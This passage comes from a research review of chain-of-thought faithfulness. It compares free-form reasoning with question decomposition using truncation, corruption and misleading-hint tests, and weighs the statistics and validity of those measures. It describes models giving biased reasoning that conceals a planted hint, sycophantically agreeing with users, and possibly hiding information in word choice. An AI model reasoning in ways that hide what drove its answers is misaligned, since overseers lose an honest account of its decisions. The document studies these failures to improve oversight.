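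The procedures ranked in the same order on all four question sets, but the gaps between them varied. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the three truncation curves were much closer together than on the other sets. Factored decomposition still seemed to depend most on its reasoning there, but by a smaller margin.

Corruption had the smallest effect on OpenBookQA, the elementary science questions, under all three procedures. Lanham and colleagues had also found low scores on OpenBookQA with their own model, equivalent to 7 for truncation and 15 for corruption. They suggest that a model relies on written reasoning when it cannot do the task without it. These questions were easy for both models, and a model that already knows which of two blocks will accelerate faster can reject a false line about it. In later experiments, Lanham and colleagues found a related effect of model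 size.

### What a changed answer shows

When a planted error changes the answer, the answer depended on the text. This is evidence that the model did not ignore its written reasoning, but the text may still leave out much of what led to the answer. In one factored decomposition about whether spiders can help aubergine farmers control parasites, the researchers changed a subanswer to say that spiders do not eat pests, and the final answer went from yes to no. This shows that the model used the subanswer about what spiders eat, but not what else it used or why it wrote the original subanswer.

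The tests measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, and Lanham and colleagues claim only that when it does, it has fewer ways to be unfaithful. They checked two of the remaining ways on free-form chains. A model might use the extra text as time for hidden computation, so they replaced the chain with dots. Accuracy did not improve, as Wei and colleagues had also found. A model might also hide information in its choice of words, so they reworded the chains, and accuracy stayed about the same. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not repeat these checks on the two decompositions.

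An unchanged answer is not conclusive either, since reasoning that the model did not need to write down can still be accurate.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) goes further and argues that tests of this kind measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent, not whether its explanations are faithful. The tests compare one output with another, and a consistent explanation may still be false.

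Zaman and Srivastava measured how well the tests recognise a faithful explanation. They gave models false facts, so that one version of a model treated Rihanna as a researcher and another treated her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons, and each reason is faithful to only one version. A good test should score the matching explanation higher, which would happen half the time by chance. Early answering did so 75% of the time for one model on one task, but between 29% and 50% of the time in the other seven combinations of model and task. Adding mistakes ranged from 41% to 60%.

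The check is limited because the two main models were small, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and on one task attempts to give the models false facts often failed. *CASE* (2026) still uses early answering and cites Zaman and Srivastava's study as ranking that test among the most reliable metrics. That ranking is only modest support, because every test in the comparison failed to beat chance on some tasks. The truncation and corruption scores are better evidence of how much the answers depend on the text than of whether the text gives the real reasons.

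## Tests that plant a misleading hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether something in the prompt biased the reasoning from the start, which cutting or corrupting the reasoning does not show. They added a feature to the prompt that pushed the model towards a wrong answer, then compared its answers with and without that feature. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried two such features on the three procedures: a wrong answer suggested by the user, and worked examples in which the correct choice is always A.

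### How the test works

The model answers the same questions with the hint and without it. The score is the biased-context accuracy change, in percentage points:

> score = accuracy with the hint − accuracy without the hint

A score of −20 means accuracy fell by 20 points when the hint was present. The drop is evidence of unfaithful reasoning only if the reasoning never mentions the hint, because readers then don't learn one of the causes of the answer.

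*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On a question about oil spills, the model reasoned that a spill usually makes fewer nutrients available, which supports choice A. When the prompt favoured B, it reasoned that oil can break down and add nutrients, which supports B. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the final answer.

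Researchers need to check by hand that the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Radhakrishnan and colleagues read samples of the reasoning and found essentially no mention of either hint. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 answers that went along with a hint and found that, for most kinds of hint, the models never mentioned it. When a user suggested an answer, GPT-3.5 acknowledged the suggestion 4% of the time.

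The accuracy score also misses some of a hint's influence. On a question with four choices, a model can switch from one wrong answer to the hinted one, which leaves its accuracy unchanged. Chua and colleagues instead count how often the model picks the hinted answer when given the hint, and subtract how often it picks that answer without the hint. The two measures agree when there are only two choices, because the hinted answer is then the only wrong one.

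Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few sentences and so may be incomplete without being false. They gave three small open models a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, then had them write many chains for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra chains made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in black squares beside the choices.

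These rates are rough, because the model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. An overseer also usually reads only one chain, and a mention in another chain that the model could have written but didn't is no help. Still, the objection limits what the test can establish. A fall in accuracy shows that the reasoning left out a cause of some answers, but the steps it did include may also have been causes.

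### A user who suggests the wrong answer

Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a remark to each question in which the user says they think a particular wrong choice is correct but are curious to hear the model's opinion. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points for chain-of-thought, 29.1 for CoT decomposition and 9.2 for factored decomposition. It fell by 16.6 points for the few-shot baseline, which uses worked examples but no written reasoning.

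Reasoning in a single context therefore made the model more suggestible than answering immediately. The steps give the model room to justify the user's answer. The effect varies among later models. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about strange pictures, each paired with a false sentence that supported the common-sense answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for the other three.

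CoT decomposition did worst, losing 7.8 points more than chain-of-thought. This goes against the researchers' guess that a biased set of subquestions and subanswers would be harder to write than a biased passage. The result is still compatible with the corruption test, in which CoT decomposition scored about three times as high as chain-of-thought. If the model relies more heavily on its subanswers, subanswers that lean towards the user's opinion will do more damage.

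The prompt format may also contribute. Unlike a free-form chain, the subanswers don't name an answer letter, so the user's is the only one suggested when the model chooses. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Factored decomposition was the least accurate of the three procedures without a hint but the most accurate with a misleading one. Subtracting each procedure's drop in accuracy from its accuracy without a hint gives 72.6% for factored decomposition, 64.7% for chain-of-thought and 56.5% for CoT decomposition.

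These drops may be larger or smaller on other questions. Half of the questions came from HotpotQA and StrategyQA, where a model that rejects the right answer has to choose the user's answer. The researchers think this probably skewed the results on those two sets. The comparison between the three procedures is still fair because all three used the same questions.

### Examples whose answer is always A

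For the other hint, the researchers reordered the choices in the 14 worked examples so that the correct one was always A. They edited the reasoning to match. For instance, if an example went through the choices one at a time, they put its subquestions in the new order.

They then left out every test question whose correct answer was A, because on those questions the pattern pushes the model towards the right answer, which could hide its effect on the rest. This filter removed half of the questions in HotpotQA and StrategyQA, and every remaining question in those sets had B as its answer.

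Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with chain-of-thought and 2.8 with CoT decomposition, and rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition, while the few-shot baseline fell by 7.1. Writing out reasoning seemed to protect accuracy here, unlike in the test with the user's suggestion. The researchers found no significant difference in faithfulness between the three procedures.

The researchers attribute the gain for factored decomposition to noise. A pattern that favours A has no obvious way of helping on questions where A is wrong, and much of the gain came from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where they had not expected it. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the correct letters were evenly spread, about 750 of the 1,200 questions remained after filtering, and two independent runs on that many questions would often differ by 2 points by chance. The typical difference is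 probably a little smaller here because both runs used the same questions. The changes for chain-of-thought and CoT decomposition could also be noise, but the 7.1-point fall for few-shot prompting is too large to be.

Turpin and colleagues had found that the same pattern had a larger effect on chain-of-thought, a fall of 4.7 points. They used an earlier model, Claude 1.0, and different questions. They also put all the worked examples in the user's message, while Radhakrishnan and colleagues formatted theirs as a conversation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider the two-choice questions the most important difference, and advise against comparing their figures with those from other experiments.

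### Averaging the two hints

The published score for each procedure is the mean of its two results:

| Procedure | Suggested wrong answer | Examples always A | Mean | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, no reasoning | −16.6 | −7.1 | −11.85 | −10.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | −21.3 | −1.2 | −11.25 | −11.3 |
| CoT decomposition | −29.1 | −2.8 | −15.95 | −16.0 |
| Factored decomposition | −9.2 | +2.1 | −3.55 | −3.6 |

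For the three reasoning procedures, the printed average matches the two test results after rounding. For the few-shot baseline it does not, so at least one of the baseline's three printed figures must be wrong. The error does not affect the argument. If the average of −10.5 and the −7.1 are right, the suggestion lowered the baseline's accuracy by 13.9 points, still less than it lowered chain-of-thought's. If the −10.5 and the −16.6 are right, the pattern of As lowered the baseline's accuracy by 4.4 points, still more than it lowered that of any of the reasoning procedures.

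Most of factored decomposition's lead comes from the test in which the user suggests an answer. Even if its 2.1-point gain is noise and the true change was zero, its mean would be −4.6, still far better than the other two methods' means. CoT decomposition is the least faithful of the three on this measure, and it ranks above chain-of-thought overall only because the overall average also includes the truncation and corruption scores.

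Chua and colleagues tested nine hints rather than just two, on GPT-3.5, and the effect varied widely. An irrelevant fact about one of the choices raised the share of answers that matched the hint by 14 points, a user's suggestion by 23, and a flawed argument for a wrong answer by 67. Placing a black square next to the correct choice in the worked examples, but next to a wrong choice in the final question, raised it by 52 points. A pattern in the examples can therefore bias a model strongly, even though the pattern of As hardly affected the reasoning procedures in the 2023 experiment.

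### How a hint gets past the isolation

Factored decomposition still lost 9.2 points to the user's suggestion, which remains in the model's context when it writes the subquestions and at recomposition.

The instructions for writing subquestions advise the model to quote the question's text in full, so a model that followed them could copy the user's opinion into an isolated call. The opinion may also affect which subquestions the model asks. If the user thinks that Paramore formed before the Shins, the model might ask only about Paramore's early years.

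In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed that reasoning a small model wrote after seeing a hint could lead it to the hinted answer even when the hint was removed. They chose 40 exam questions on which a hint had been effective, and for each one a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They put the chain's opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times from each cutoff point. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, so hints may work partly by making the model reconsider less.

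A slanted list of subquestions should carry less of the hint than a slanted chain of thought, because the model answers each subquestion in an isolated call. The 2023 experiment did not measure how much less.

During recomposition, the model is told to defer to the subanswers, which should limit the hint's influence. This instruction helps little when the subanswers support several choices or when an isolated call has returned "Unknown".

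Zaman and Srivastava have a way of measuring two similar routes in free-form chains. The direct effect is the rise in the probability of the hinted answer when they add the hint but keep a chain that the model wrote without it. For the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep a chain that the model wrote with it:

> direct effect = *p*(hinted answer | hint, clean chain) − *p*(hinted answer | no hint, clean chain)
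>
> indirect effect = *p*(hinted answer | no hint, slanted chain) − *p*(hinted answer | no hint, clean chain)

The professor's hint had an indirect effect through the chains in all three small models, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. On OpenBookQA, the direct effect was larger in Google's Gemma 3 4B and the indirect effect was larger in Meta's Llama 3 8B. For factored decomposition, the 2023 experiment measured only the total effect of 9.2 points. Measuring the direct and indirect effects separately would show how much of it came through the subquestions and how much entered at recomposition.

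It also leaves open how much of the improvement over the other procedures comes from isolation. Lai and Huang measured the effect of isolation separately for accuracy, but not for faithfulness. In their two-call procedure, one call describes the picture and another weighs the description against the accompanying text, with instructions to favour a confident description. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% with a single call, 63.7% with two calls that both received the false text, and 84.2% when the describing call did not receive it. Splitting the task and changing the instructions therefore added 55.8 points, and hiding the text added another 20.5. Hiding the text added 3.5 to 8.2 points for four other models and lowered the accuracy of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by 5.2 points. Some of factored decomposition's resistance to the user's suggestion may likewise come from its stages and its instruction to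 defer.

### The sycophancy results

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but decided not to count this test. They took 200 questions from each of three sets, on philosophy, research on language processing, and politics, that Perez, Ringer and colleagues had produced with a language model in 2022. In each question, the user describes themselves and their beliefs, then asks about a related topic without proposing an answer, so the model has to infer which answer they would like.

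The score is the share of answers that disagree with the user's view. It was 14.7% for factored decomposition, 5.2% for CoT decomposition and 4.7% for chain-of-thought. Without written reasoning, it was 8.3% with worked examples and 9.2% without them. The researchers expected 50% from a model that ignored the user's views. That ceiling is only approximate for the philosophy questions, because the breakdown of answers in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) shows that some have up to six choices. Such a model would disagree with the user on more than half of those questions.

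When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the model openly discussed the user's views and tried to answer in line with them. Such an answer may be poor, but its reasoning does not hide what influenced it. The silence condition fails, so a high rate of agreement is no longer a sign of unfaithfulness. Factored decomposition's apparent success here is therefore not further evidence that its reasoning is faithful.

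The researchers also doubted that factored decomposition had made the model less inclined to please the user. They thought it more likely that the model had left relevant details about the user out of its subquestions, so the isolated calls could not work out what the user believed. The description of the user remained in context outside those calls, and about 85% of the final answers still agreed with the user.

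## The accuracy lost as the structure gets stricter

Factored decomposition held up best against a misleading hint, but without a hint it gave the fewest correct answers of the three reasoning procedures. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model answer the same 1,200 questions with each procedure and with the two baselines that include no written reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers:

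| Questions | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | CoT decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| Other three sets, mean | 71.4 | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 81.4 |
| All four sets, mean | 72.8 | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

The middle row, which combines StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, is calculated from the published figures in the other two rows and could be off by 0.1 because of rounding. The researchers found much the same ranking on every set, with chain-of-thought first, followed by CoT decomposition, factored decomposition, few-shot and zero-shot.

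On average, the example questions and answers helped about as much as the reasoning did. Adding 14 questions with only their answers raised average accuracy by 6.9 points, and adding chain-of-thought reasoning to those examples raised it by another 6.3. On HotpotQA, however, the examples alone made no difference, and chain-of-thought added 10.3 points.

### Format and isolation

Accuracy fell by 4.2 points from chain-of-thought to factored decomposition. Putting the reasoning into subquestions and subanswers, still in one context, lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, from 86.0% to 85.6%, or about 5 questions in 1,200. Moving the subquestions into separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8 points, to 81.8%, or about 46 questions in 1,200. Factored decomposition gave wrong answers to 18.2% of questions, about 30% more than chain-of-thought (14.0%).

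The loss can also be expressed as the share of chain-of-thought's benefit that each decomposition kept:

> share kept = (accuracy − few-shot accuracy) ÷ (chain-of-thought accuracy − few-shot accuracy)

CoT decomposition kept 5.9 of the 6.3 points that chain-of-thought gained over few-shot prompting, or 94%. Factored decomposition kept 2.1 points, or one third. These shares depend heavily on the baseline. Measured from zero-shot accuracy, factored decomposition kept 9.0 of 13.2 points, or 68%, but that figure includes the gain from the few-shot examples as well as the gain from reasoning.

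Answering subquestions in isolation lowered accuracy by about the same amount everywhere, 3.7 points on HotpotQA and an average of 3.8 on the other three sets. The loss mattered more on those three because reasoning had improved accuracy less there. Factored decomposition still beat few-shot prompting by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and kept 58% of chain-of-thought's gain, compared with an average of only 0.8 points and about 16% on the other sets. The researchers saw the largest gains from reasoning on HotpotQA and StrategyQA, so factored decomposition's average gain on elementary science and common misconceptions was probably even smaller than 0.8 points. On those questions, it gave users reasoning to inspect but was hardly more accurate than asking for an answer alone.

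"Isolation" here covers everything that changed between the two decompositions, including the hiding of the question. Bu and colleagues later measured the accuracy lost from hiding the question alone.

### The exception on StrategyQA

CoT decomposition scored higher than chain-of-thought only on StrategyQA, with 88.0% against 87.0%. That is a difference of three questions out of 300 (264 correct against 261). It was behind by two questions on HotpotQA and by about six in total on the other two datasets.

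A lead of three questions is small, especially on this dataset. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), the paper that introduced StrategyQA, reports that its authors answered 100 of the questions with access to Wikipedia and failed on 13. In ten cases they had trouble finding the evidence, and in the other three the wording was ambiguous enough to support the opposite answer. If about 3% of the questions have a disputable answer, a one-point difference is weak evidence that one procedure produces better reasoning than the other. It does suggest that the question-and-answer format does no serious harm on questions that suit it.

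### How much could be chance

A different draw of 1,200 questions would have given slightly different percentages. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for a score *p* on *n* questions, and for the difference between two independent scores:

> standard error of a score = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)
>
> standard error of a difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

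For CoT decomposition, √(0.856 × 0.144 ÷ 1,200) is about 1.0 percentage point. For factored decomposition, √(0.818 × 0.182 ÷ 1,200) is about 1.1. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 1.5 points. The same calculation from the published averages gives:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought over CoT decomposition | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
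| CoT decomposition over factored decomposition | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Chain-of-thought over factored decomposition | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Factored decomposition over few-shot | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

By convention, a difference is usually distinguished from chance if it is at least about two standard errors. The accuracy loss from isolation meets that threshold. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 6.8 points, so the loss is probably real but its size is uncertain. The loss from the format falls below the threshold, and its interval of about −2.4 to 3.2 points is consistent with either a small benefit or a loss nearly as large as the one from isolation.

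These standard errors are probably too large, because they are calculated as if each procedure had answered different questions, when all of them answered the same ones. A question that is hard for the model under one procedure tends to be hard under another, so part of the variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The exact correction requires the results for each question, which cannot be recovered from the averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many thousands of pairs of models, with both models in a pair answering the same questions. It found a rule of thumb that holds on many tests, which is that the standard error of the difference between two scores is about as large as the standard error of one score.

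That would reduce the standard error here from about 1.5 points to about 1.1. The accuracy lost to isolation would then be about three and a half standard errors, and the accuracy lost to the format would still be well under one. Even then, a difference of 0.4 points would need about 30,000 questions to reach two standard errors.

Factored decomposition's advantage over few-shot prompting remains doubtful in either case, since even with the smaller error it is just under two standard errors. The estimated share of one third is therefore imprecise, and the true share could be close to zero or above one half.

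On a single set of 300 questions, the standard error of a difference is close to 3 points, or about 2 by Wang's rule. Neither the 3.7-point drop from isolation on HotpotQA nor the one-point reversal on StrategyQA would be convincing alone. Chain-of-thought's 10.3-point gain over few-shot prompting on HotpotQA is large enough to be convincing alone. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual formulas tend to give error bars that are too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A set of 300 is near that limit, which is another reason to rely on the averages.

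These calculations don't account for the choice of prompts or model. A larger sample of test questions would not show whether a different set of 14 worked examples would have produced clearer subquestions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had little confidence that the ranking would hold generally.

### What went wrong in the isolated calls

The researchers read samples of the reasoning and found the decompositions generally sensible. They also described three problems with factored decomposition but did not count how often each occurred.

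Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question. *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a later system that looks up each subquestion in a collection of texts. Its second subquestion was "What was the home city of this author?" The subquestion didn't name the author, so the search returned irrelevant text and the system's final answer was wrong. The correct answer was Vienna.

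To see how common the problem was, Zhu and colleagues sampled 300 questions from each of three datasets, including HotpotQA, and measured how much of the relevant text appeared in the top two search results. This fell by an average of 18% from the first subquestion to the second, and they found that the second often lacked a specific name. The model in the 2023 experiment had no search tool, but the same difficulty arises when a model has to recall facts about an unnamed author in an isolated call.

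The model also repeated subquestions that had failed. Suppose an isolated call answers the question about "this author" with "Unknown". The call that updates the list has the original question in its context, so it could replace "this author" with a name. In some cases the model instead wrote the same subquestion again and still got no answer. Repeating the question might help if the first call had failed to recall a fact, but not if the name is missing, because the new call has no more information than the first.

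The third problem was a set of subanswers that supported more than one choice, as in the earlier question about when to watch out for vampires. The isolated call that produced "During a new moon" had not received the choices. None of them mentioned a new moon (one mentioned a full moon), so the subanswer did not help the model choose between them at recomposition.

CoT decomposition keeps the choices in context, but the model still got the same question wrong. It wrote that vampires are fictional, that in mythology they are active at night, and that you would want to watch out for them at night, and it chose "at night". Subanswers can therefore conflict even when subquestions are not answered in isolation, although in this example the last subanswer matched one of the choices. The researchers add that the model could still answer correctly when its subanswers conflicted. In that case, the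 explanation does not show a reader why the model preferred one choice.

Isolation can also waste useful subanswers. The model often began with a general subquestion about the topic. For a question about which of two blocks speeds up more under the same force, the first subquestion was what Newton's second law is. CoT decomposition keeps that answer in context for everything that follows, but in factored decomposition a later isolated call receives it only if the model copies it into the new subquestion. The model's next subquestion named the law but left out the formula. The isolated call still got the right answer, presumably because the model had learned the law in training, but the missing text could matter more on a less familiar topic.

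These problems could explain the whole loss even if they were infrequent, because a net loss of 46 answers in 1,200 is about one question in 26. But without a count of them, we can't tell how much of the loss came from badly worded subquestions and how much came from answering even good ones separately.

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how separating subquestions affects accuracy in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*. They wrote one decomposition for each question with a language model's help and checked every one by hand, so that faulty subquestions could not explain the results. Nine models answered the subquestions both in a single call and in separate calls that included neither the original question nor the other steps. On HotpotQA, seven models were less accurate with separate calls, one was equally accurate and one was more accurate. The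 average loss was 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 in the 2023 experiment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with separate calls on all six sets, losing an average of 3.9 and 3.7 points respectively. Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better on all six, by an average of 3.4 points. Separate calls can evidently lower accuracy even when the subquestions are sound, though not for every model.

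The comparison applies only to the second step of the 2023 loss, and it is not an exact repeat. The questions were open-ended, and the answer to the last subquestion was the final answer, with no recomposition. The single-call prompt also included worked examples that Madhwal and colleagues do not describe for the separate calls, and these examples may account for part of the difference.

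## Whether the trade-off comes partly from the measures

In the 2023 experiment, average accuracy fell as the structure became stricter. It is less clear whether faithfulness rose at each step. CoT decomposition did better than chain-of-thought when the researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning but worse when they planted a hint, so the answer depends on how one combines the tests. It also depends on whether the tests measure faithfulness at all, or partly give higher scores to less accurate methods.

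### Combining three measures into one score

Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescale truncation sensitivity, corruption sensitivity and biased-context accuracy change to run from 0 to 1. They average the three with equal weights, but do not claim that they are equally important. They plot this average against accuracy, with one point for each procedure, and call the result a Pareto frontier.

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and faithfulness and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of methods that no other method dominates. A method with 80% accuracy and a lower faithfulness score than chain-of-thought would be off the frontier, since there would be no reason to choose it. All three methods are on the frontier if ranking them by faithfulness gives the reverse of ranking them by accuracy. The researchers hope that further training will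 produce a method that dominates all three.

They do not specify how they convert the measures, so the formula below is an assumption. It is a common choice, which stretches each measure so that the worst of the three procedures gets 0 and the best gets 1:

> stretched score = (result − worst result) ÷ (best result − worst result)

On the hint tests, for example, chain-of-thought lost 11.3 points, the worst procedure lost 16.0 and the best lost 3.6. Chain-of-thought therefore scores (16.0 − 11.3) ÷ (16.0 − 3.6) = 0.38.

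| Procedure | Truncation | Corruption | Hint tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| CoT decomposition | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Factored decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One can instead divide the original percentages by 100, using 100 minus the points lost for the hint tests. The averages are then 0.36 for chain-of-thought, 0.41 for CoT decomposition and 0.50 for factored decomposition. The order is the same, but factored decomposition now scores about a fifth higher than CoT decomposition rather than more than three times as high. Neither version is the correct one, so the distances between the points on such a plot mean little.

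A stretched score of 1.00 also means only that no other procedure in the comparison did better, not that the reasoning is fully faithful. The scores can change when the comparison does. For example, zero-shot prompting lost 34.1 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The other hint doesn't apply to it, because it has no worked examples to reorder. If the scale for the hint tests started at that loss, the average would rise from 0.13 to 0.25 for chain-of-thought and from 0.30 to 0.49 for CoT decomposition, with no change in how either behaved.

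Factored decomposition had the best result on all three measures, so it leads however one weights them. The order of the other two depends on the weights. If the hint tests get a share *w* of the total and the other two measures split the rest equally, the stretched scores are:

> chain-of-thought = 0.38 × *w*
>
> CoT decomposition = 0.44 × (1 − *w*)

These are equal when *w* is about 54%. Weighting three measures equally gives the hint tests 33%. Someone who considers biased reasoning as serious as ignored reasoning would give them 50%, which leaves CoT decomposition barely ahead, at 0.22 to 0.19. Above 54%, chain-of-thought is both more accurate and more faithful, so CoT decomposition drops off the frontier. With the unstretched percentages, the threshold is about 68%.

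CoT decomposition's lead over chain-of-thought also comes almost entirely from the corruption test. If only the truncation and hint results were averaged, chain-of-thought would score higher, at 0.19 to 0.05. The evidence that faithfulness rises at both steps is therefore much weaker than the evidence that factored decomposition scores highest.

Later work gives a reason to be wary of any such average. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) covers experiments that trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness and then tested them on others. Gains on one test that alters the text in a model's context did not consistently carry over to other such tests. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports trade-offs between different aspects of faithfulness and concludes that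 it is not a single objective. CoT decomposition, for example, has a higher average but a worse result on the hint tests.

### Why a less accurate method might look more faithful

The truncation and corruption tests both count changed answers. An answer may change because it depended on the reasoning, or because the model was unsure and would have answered differently on a second attempt anyway. A method that leaves the model less certain would get a higher faithfulness score without being any more faithful. Factored decomposition is the least accurate of the three methods, so this could explain part of its lead in faithfulness scores.

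A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the trade-off might come from the measures. Suppose that isolating the subquestions makes the model guess blindly on some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. On a question with *k* choices, a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*k*, and two independent guesses differ with the same probability. If tampering with the reasoning only makes the model guess again, the share of changed answers rises by exactly as much as accuracy falls.

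The effect is larger if the model hesitates between answers but usually picks the right one. If it is right 70% of the time on a question with two choices, it is wrong 30% of the time, but two attempts differ 42% of the time. In this kind of case, the share of changed answers can approach twice the share of wrong ones. Comparing the accuracy lost at each step with the rise in sensitivity gives:

| Step | Accuracy lost | Rise in truncation sensitivity | Rise in corruption sensitivity |
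|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought to CoT decomposition | 0.4 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| CoT decomposition to factored decomposition | 3.8 | 8.8 | 4.9 |

By this reckoning, the 3.8 points of accuracy lost to isolation could come with a rise of 3.8 to 7.6 points in changed answers. That would account for most or all of the 4.9-point rise in corruption sensitivity and about 43% to 86% of the 8.8-point rise in truncation sensitivity. The objection is therefore serious for the step from CoT decomposition to factored decomposition, but it explains almost none of the 19.1-point rise from chain-of-thought to CoT decomposition.

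The estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. A model can become more hesitant without becoming less accurate overall, which would change more answers than estimated. It can also be confidently wrong because a subanswer is false, and such answers may be stable, which would mean fewer changes than estimated. Running each procedure twice without tampering and counting the answers that change would test this directly, but the published results include no such control.

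Researchers can also score only the samples with a correct final answer, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. This would make the three procedures easier to compare, but would not remove lucky guesses.

In the online discussion after the 2023 paper's release, one co-author raised a related problem. When every question has a single correct answer, a measure that can show faithfulness only when the model makes mistakes works poorly on a model that rarely makes them. If the model answers correctly with all, half or none of its reasoning, its answer never changes, and the test can't detect whether the reasoning was an accurate account of how the model reached that answer. The co-author was explaining results for larger models, but the argument also applies to a more accurate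 way of prompting the same model.

### The link between accuracy and changed answers

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined a simpler measure that Lanham and colleagues had used to compare models of different sizes. Lanham and colleagues chose it because it predicted the results of the truncation and corruption tests well and took much less computing. The model answers each question once with a chain-of-thought and once without:

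> unfaithfulness = number of questions with the same answer both times ÷ number of questions

If the two answers agree, the model probably did not need the chain to reach its answer. But high accuracy also limits how often the answers can differ. A model that gets 92% of the questions right each time gets only 8% wrong each time, so its two answers must agree on at least 84% of the questions.

Meta's Llama 2 70B came close to that case on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It got 92.4% right without a chain and 91.8% with one, and its two answers agreed on 91.9% of questions. On algebra word problems, it got 26.0% right without a chain and 35.4% with one, and its answers agreed on only 39.4%. The model's reasoning therefore gets a much higher faithfulness score on algebra, but this may be mainly because the model was bad at algebra.

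Bentham and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on eight multiple-choice sets, including OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. The models came from three families:

- Llama 2, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training)
- Google's FLAN-T5 and the related FLAN-UL2, with 77 million to 20 billion
- Pythia DPO, with 70 million to 2.8 billion

Within the Llama 2 family, the larger models looked less faithful, as Lanham and colleagues had found with Anthropic's models. For the smallest models, the measure could be misleading. The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought on all 500 of its ARC-Easy questions, which would make it completely unfaithful. But the answers matched because it tended to pick the same letter, and only 22.8% were right, about what guessing would achieve.

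To correct for this habit, the researchers asked each question again without a chain and with the choices shuffled. They then divided the original measure by how often the model picked the same letter:

> normalised unfaithfulness = share of same answers with and without a chain ÷ share of same letters after shuffling

A hypothetical model that always picks A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A second hypothetical model, which chooses among four options by their content, picks the same letter after shuffling only about a quarter of the time. If the chain leaves 90% of its answers unchanged, this model scores 0.90 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6. The correction therefore makes weak models with a favourite letter look much more faithful than capable ones.

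The researchers then measured the relationship with accuracy using *R*², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another. It was 0.025 before the correction and 0.740 after it. More accurate models appeared to reason less faithfully. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure mostly tracks accuracy, not that accurate models really reason less faithfully, and they advise against using it to assess faithfulness.

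The correction itself produces some of that relationship. As a model gets better at following the content, it picks the same letter less often after shuffling, so the denominator shrinks and the score rises. But the researchers also tried a version without division, in which the choices were in a different order with the chain than without it, so that a preference for one letter no longer made the answers agree. In that version, *R*² rose to 0.862.

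In that version, Llama 2 70B was right on 77.0% of a harder science set and 91.1% of ARC-Easy when it used a chain. Its answers agreed on 75.2% and 89.2%. Accuracy and agreement were both about 14 points higher on ARC-Easy, as the calculation with blind guesses would predict. The match was much looser on the algebra problems.

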